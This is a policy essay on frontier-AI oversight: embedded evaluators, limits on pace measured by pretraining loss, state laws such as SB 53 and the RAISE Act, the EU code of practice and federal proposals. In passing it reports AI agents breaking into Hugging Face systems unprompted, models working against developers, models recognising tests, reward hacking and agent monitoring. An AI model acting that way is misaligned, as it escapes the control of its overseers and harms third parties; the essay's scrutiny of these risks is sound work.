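OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised, which would let evaluators follow up unexpected findings. OpenAI instead gives each team the access it needs to answer a set of agreed questions. For example, Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether they have tried to do so inside the company, and whether anyone would notice. These are very good questions, but Apollo's team will leave after four months, whereas Amodei's plan called for ongoing access.

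Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a researcher's mistaken remark. But a frank remark may be the only evidence that a team skipped a test, and OpenAI could keep that remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

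OpenAI announced the agreements under pressure. California had just sued it, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but objects that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. If he is right, the accord allowed OpenAI to be judged against a promise that was easier to keep.

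Six people is also very few for a company the size of Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the bank comparison weakens Anthropic's case, since large banks get whole teams of examiners and established procedures. He expects that six people would miss a lot if they had to read the company's internal reports while designing their own tests. The number of evaluators could grow, but Krell's point holds for the first reports.

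Redactions are a further limit. METR's separate study of how fast Anthropic was developing AI had to leave out some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, ETV Bharat reported. But he argued that publishing what was speeding up Anthropic's development would help others go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the public has to trust METR's judgement on the findings it left out.

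The same study shows why access is still useful. After reading it, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration." If Anthropic disagrees, it now has to publicly dispute the judgment of someone whose colleagues have seen its internal data.

Evaluators could check promises about pace in the same way. Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. METR's staff inside the company might be able to confirm both dates. The blog also points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing to go public, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is some reason to believe the delay is real even without an evaluator, but there is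 no reason to expect the next one to be as well documented.

### Why a limit on pace needs an agreed measure

An evaluator can confirm that a developer has kept to a limit only if both know what the limit measures. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants it to measure pretraining loss because he thinks pretraining creates most of a model's potential and later training mainly brings it out.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* sets out Pachocki's evidence. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw dramatic new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open problems one after another. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree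 on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. They wouldn't need to know exactly where the danger begins. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation failed when participants were uncertain about that point.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be, but loss misses much of the capability added by reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had promised in early 2024 not to lower its loss by more than 0.01 a year, it could still have gone from GPT-4o to o3, whose losses differ by only about 0.002. That step would have raised its score on a general index of capability from 127 to 149, according to the figures IT之家 gives from Kaplan's paper. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

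A limit on loss might even make models less safe. If developers relied more on reinforcement learning, badly designed rewards could teach their models to chase a score by any means. Kaplan also reports that Anthropic's larger recent models do better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour. The small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. If size causes the improvement, a limit on pretraining could hold back the better-behaved models. However, Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which could make the larger ones look better than they are.

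Companies' published losses also aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the test text and on how each model splits text into pieces. Smaller pieces are generally easier to predict. An evaluator could largely solve this by running every developer's model on the same secret text and measuring the error per character. This measure wouldn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so it could only be part of a limit.

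Other simple measures have their own gaps. A limit on computing power at 10^26 operations, a threshold that some laws use, would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, because Anthropic trained them with less. In September, Anthropic proposed three further measures, which Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes:

- **How much AI research AI does.** Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development from August, and took part in more than 90%.
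- **How well the company supervises its agents.** Monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, which comes to at least 21,000 blocked decisions.
- **How much computing power goes to safety.** In one week in July it was 6% of the total used for AI research and development.

Of these measures, the share of research led by AI is the closest to what worries Amodei, but it is easy to dispute. If a person suggests an experiment and Claude designs, runs and interprets it, one company might say that Claude led the work and another that the person did. A rule that stopped developers at 50% would encourage them to credit the person. Kaplan's preferred mixture of measures would be harder to game, since a developer would have to hide its progress on all of them.

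OpenAI and Anthropic have at least begun to exchange the necessary data. OpenAI published the loss of its models over time in November, although this showed competitors where it stood, and Kaplan published Anthropic's on 4 December, "responding in kind". No contract required either disclosure. The exchange is a small example of the conditional cooperation that a larger agreement would need. However, in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they know who is ahead.

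### Should voluntary rules come first?

The best argument for starting with voluntary rules is that nobody yet knows which tests work. If Congress had written Pachocki's measure into law in November, Kaplan's objections would have come too late. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would try a test, find its faults and make it compulsory once it was reliable. A voluntary scheme can also start quickly. METR's six evaluators were working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's essay, while the draft executive order stalled within months.

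Voluntary schemes can also give lawmakers facts they wouldn't otherwise have. Before METR's study, outsiders could only guess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They now have an estimate from people who saw the internal data, though they can't check all of it.

Critics reply that companies will volunteer only for rules they find acceptable. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Stan also lists Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive and British deputy prime minister, among the critics of self-regulation. Amodei largely agrees. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

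The problem gets worse if legislators treat a voluntary scheme as a reason not to pass a law. A company with an auditor, an internal team and a board committee can tell them that it already does what they want. The carmakers kept their modest pledge on automatic braking and then challenged a stricter rule in court. Mowshowitz, who supports outside audits, worries that a developer determined to get around them could write a risk report that met every formal requirement but revealed very little.

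The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Altman's promise of employee-level access became narrower, as the critics would predict. But the companies themselves had asked for federal oversight of the standards body, which lost it because the administration couldn't agree. Their request suggests that some developers want a law that binds their rivals too.

Hassabis and Amodei both want testing to become compulsory, so they disagree mainly about what should happen until then. A voluntary period is much easier to defend if it has an end date. Developers could agree, for example, that a test will become a legal requirement after a year unless an independent review finds it unreliable. The accord's signatories accepted only that a law might make sense one day.

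### Developers outside the agreement

Some large American companies haven't signed the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's proposal in July and attended the White House meeting, but did not sign. The six companies could probably bring in more American developers easily, since the accord requires little of its signatories and carries some prestige.

Chinese developers are a harder problem. Hassabis wants his tests to cover every frontier model, from any country and with open or closed weights. But as TechCentral points out, he doesn't explain how an American body would make DeepSeek or Zhipu submit to them. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, takes nearly the opposite view of safety, arguing that security comes from giving many people access to the technology.

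The United States could bar untested models from its market. This would matter to developers that hope to sell there, but less to those that give their weights away, because people can download a model without its developer's help. A ban could still stop American cloud companies from hosting those models, which would protect American users to some extent but wouldn't slow development in China.

How much this weakens an American agreement depends on how far ahead American developers are. If they lost 60 days on one generation of models while Moonshot kept its pace, the 93-day gap that Raschka measured would shrink to 33 days, and a second 60-day delay would close it. The gap would probably shrink by less than this, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly.

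Amodei wants to protect the US lead with export controls on chips while the US government negotiates with Beijing. These aims partly conflict, because China has less reason to agree to a joint limit with a country that is trying to hold it back. But China might also have less reason to negotiate if it expected to catch up soon.

So far the two governments have taken only a small step. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote. If American AI agents broke into Chinese systems without anyone's orders, in an accident like the one in July, a quick call might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack.

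But a hotline doesn't limit what either side builds. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 but didn't sign their first agreements limiting strategic nuclear weapons until 1972. Those agreements relied on satellite images, in which each side could count the other's missile silos. Satellite images can also show a data centre, but not whether the computers inside are training a new model or running an old one.

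## Laws that turn company commitments into duties

No regulator could enforce the companies' 2026 pledges, but by then California, New York and the European Union had begun to give legal force to developers' own policies. In this process, usually called codification, companies first develop a practice, such as publishing a safety framework. A law then requires every large developer to publish a framework and follow it, and a public authority can punish a developer that doesn't.

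A law that makes safety commitments binding reduces a developer's fear of being the only one to keep them. Suppose developers A and B both promise three weeks of outside testing before each release. Without a law, A has to worry that B will quietly skip the tests and launch first. If B risks a penalty for skipping them, A can keep its own promise with less fear.

But this works only if B made the same promise. If B promised only one week of testing, it can follow its framework and still launch two weeks before A. A law that makes each developer follow its own framework therefore addresses broken promises, but addressing weak ones requires a common minimum, such as three weeks of testing for every developer.

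Such a law may even encourage weaker promises, because a company can't be punished for breaking a promise it never made. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has one document for California's law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and another "for real", the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The table is based on the enacted California text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the final New York text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

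| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
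| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

Both laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, protects its model weights and manages the dangers of using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and must not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

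SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. New York's law has no such protection, but unlike California's, it lets its new office write detailed rules and consider further reporting duties. Developers will pay the office's costs.

Neither law sets a minimum level of safety for models or lets the state stop a release because a model is dangerous. A developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Both laws would therefore allow a developer to remove a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February.

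The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company with the full duties. If a company had a one-in-two chance of getting caught, that fine would deter only breaches worth less than $500,000 to it. A few weeks' lead on a flagship model is worth far more than that. Bad publicity and legal costs probably matter more to a developer than the fine.

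The computing threshold is also starting to exclude models it was meant to cover. According to Kaplan's December paper, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, so the law may not require public reports on them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

### How the duties shrank

Both laws began as stricter proposals. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after objections from the industry and signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

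Amendments to SB 53 before it passed cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. But the industry was divided. Anthropic supported the bill, while two trade groups opposed it and three more wanted it amended, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

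The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Both also lost their requirements for outside audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed and that those that became law mirrored what companies already did. It places Illinois SB 315, which is now law, and two pending bills, Michigan H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts S. 2630, in the same category.

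### The first year of enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. The framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research once the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. The group said GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have added the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model, according to Fortune (2026).

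If a developer can interpret an ambiguity in its own favour when it releases a model, the duty to follow the framework doesn't constrain it much. A court could reject that interpretation, but only if the attorney general brings a case, because SB 53 lets nobody else sue for the penalty.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out three of the law's four kinds of critical incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether OpenAI's agents did that.

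California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, though other ways of counting could make the total much higher. A bigger advantage for the state is that the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from unlawful conduct, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties.

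OpenAI responded that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

These events are useful evidence about how the laws are written, including which breaches a prosecutor could prove and where the definitions are too narrow, but they can't show whether SB 53 has made AI safer. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). California will start publishing yearly anonymised summaries of incidents in 2027 and New York in 2028, but a rising count could mean more accidents or more honest reporting. Better evidence would be a developer delaying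 a model because its lawyers said the framework required it.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding but broadly worded duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups. They published three drafts before the final version in July 2025. The experts also held separate workshops with developers, which campaigners said gave the industry too much influence.

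The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Regulators can also add smaller models they consider dangerous. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

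Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. They still write the criteria themselves, much as they did under the Seoul commitments, but a public authority can now ask to see their reasoning and reject it.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

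A company that signs gets a simpler way to show that it obeys the Act. The European Commission said it would concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the code, and that it might take their commitments into account when setting fines. Meta, which did not sign, has to obey the same Act but must show in its own way that its measures are good enough, and it can expect more questions. Refusing to sign the code therefore puts a developer at a disadvantage, while refusing the White House or Seoul pledges did not.

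The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The office can now demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

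With these powers, the Commission could enforce a much stricter standard than either state can. After four months, it is too early to know how readily the Commission will use them against American companies.

### The federal proposals of 2026

The Trump administration opposed state AI laws before it had a federal law to replace them. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration's wider aim is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

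In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered requiring the government to review the most capable models before release. The executive order issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme.

In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, then stop states from regulating the same frontier safety risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, would have to evaluate each frontier model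 before release. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision analysis, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without the results, so understaffing at CAISI would not delay releases. Khan also worries that there might be no working rules at the state or federal level for some years. Congress could override the state laws in a day, but several of the tests meant to replace them don't exist yet, including any agreed measure of whether a model is escaping human control.

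Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published about a week after OpenAI's blueprint, details his stronger plan for an aviation-style regulator. An approved third party would test each frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He limits this power to the four dangers and wants protections against political favouritism. Those protections matter especially to Anthropic because the government had already penalised it in the Pentagon dispute.

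In November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the developers.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside each developer.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does essentially all the work of building its successor.
5. The law paces the frontier as a whole.

Anthropic already does much of what the first three would require, so they would mostly bring its rivals up to the same level. The last two go beyond codifying existing practice, because no developer has a settled practice for Congress to copy, and they would constrain Anthropic too.

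| Proposal | Could anyone block a release? | Could states go further? |
|---|---|---|
| White House order, June | No, because developers choose whether to take part | Yes, though the administration opposes state AI laws |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | No, CAISI evaluates but can't block | Not on the same frontier safety risks |
| Amodei's proposals, June and November | Yes, the government | Yes, in most areas |

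OpenAI and Amodei are closer on lawsuits. OpenAI's blueprint would not give developers blanket protection from liability for severe harms, and Amodei says that obeying the law should not by itself protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. Developers who could still be sued would have a reason to do more than the statute requires. But as Khan notes, OpenAI states this only as a principle, which Congress would have to turn into a standard that courts could apply.

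### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump can still veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks supporters of a strong law don't yet have those votes. He also thinks that, after a large voter backlash against AI, the new Congress is unlikely to override state laws with weaker federal ones. He sees a court challenge as the bigger danger to the state laws.

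This makes California the most likely source of a stricter American rule in the next few months. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. Under the main recommendations, as reported in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training as well as before release. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit how far developers use AI to build more capable AI.

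The panel also proposed fixes for several weaknesses of SB 53. Its proposals would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California would license auditors and might assign them to developers so that developers couldn't choose their own. A METR employee had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

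None of this is law. California legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. Wiblin argues that developers couldn't escape a strict law by leaving California, because they can't move all their researchers within months and the law could still apply to companies that do business there. This is probably true for the next year but less certain over the next five.

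Federal contracts could limit a state law even without preemption. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the state's next law keeps that exception, the Pentagon could weaken that law through its contracts with developers.

### Do company-written rules become the ceiling?

At the G7 summit in June, Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the offer if they and civil society help write the standards and someone enforces them. The article takes its models from finance, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. A country that ignores those standards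 risks being blacklisted, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with it.

Legislatures have practical reasons to base laws on what companies already do. The companies know more than any government about how their models work, and they are less likely to fight rules they helped to write. A legislature can also pass such a law quickly.

The objection is that rules which start as company practice tend not to go beyond it. A developer that has to do only what it already does will use its political influence to keep the rules that way. Khan adds that a regulator which keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most, which in AI means the developers. The largest firms had similar influence over the industry codes of 1933.

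The history of SB 53 supports the objection up to Newsom's signing, but less so afterwards. Illinois went on to require the outside audits that California and New York had dropped. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, made that request in August 2026. Three months later Newsom's panel revived the shutdown power, which CSIS's analysis through June had described as having lost support. OpenAI and the panel acted after the Hugging Face break-in, so their moves don't show that a weak first law leads to a stronger one by itself, only that it need not prevent one if states remain free to act. Preemption would take away that freedom, so it is the part of OpenAI's blueprint most likely to make today's practice the most that the law can require.

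Bank regulation offers a partial remedy. From the 2000s, international rules let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, and many banks' models produced low figures that let them hold less capital. In 2017 regulators agreed that banks could still use their own models, but that a bank's total measured risk could not fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. AI law could similarly let developers write their own frameworks as long as they meet a public minimum. SB 53 already has a yearly review that could help keep such a minimum up to date, but the review currently covers only which models and companies the law applies to, not what those companies have to do.
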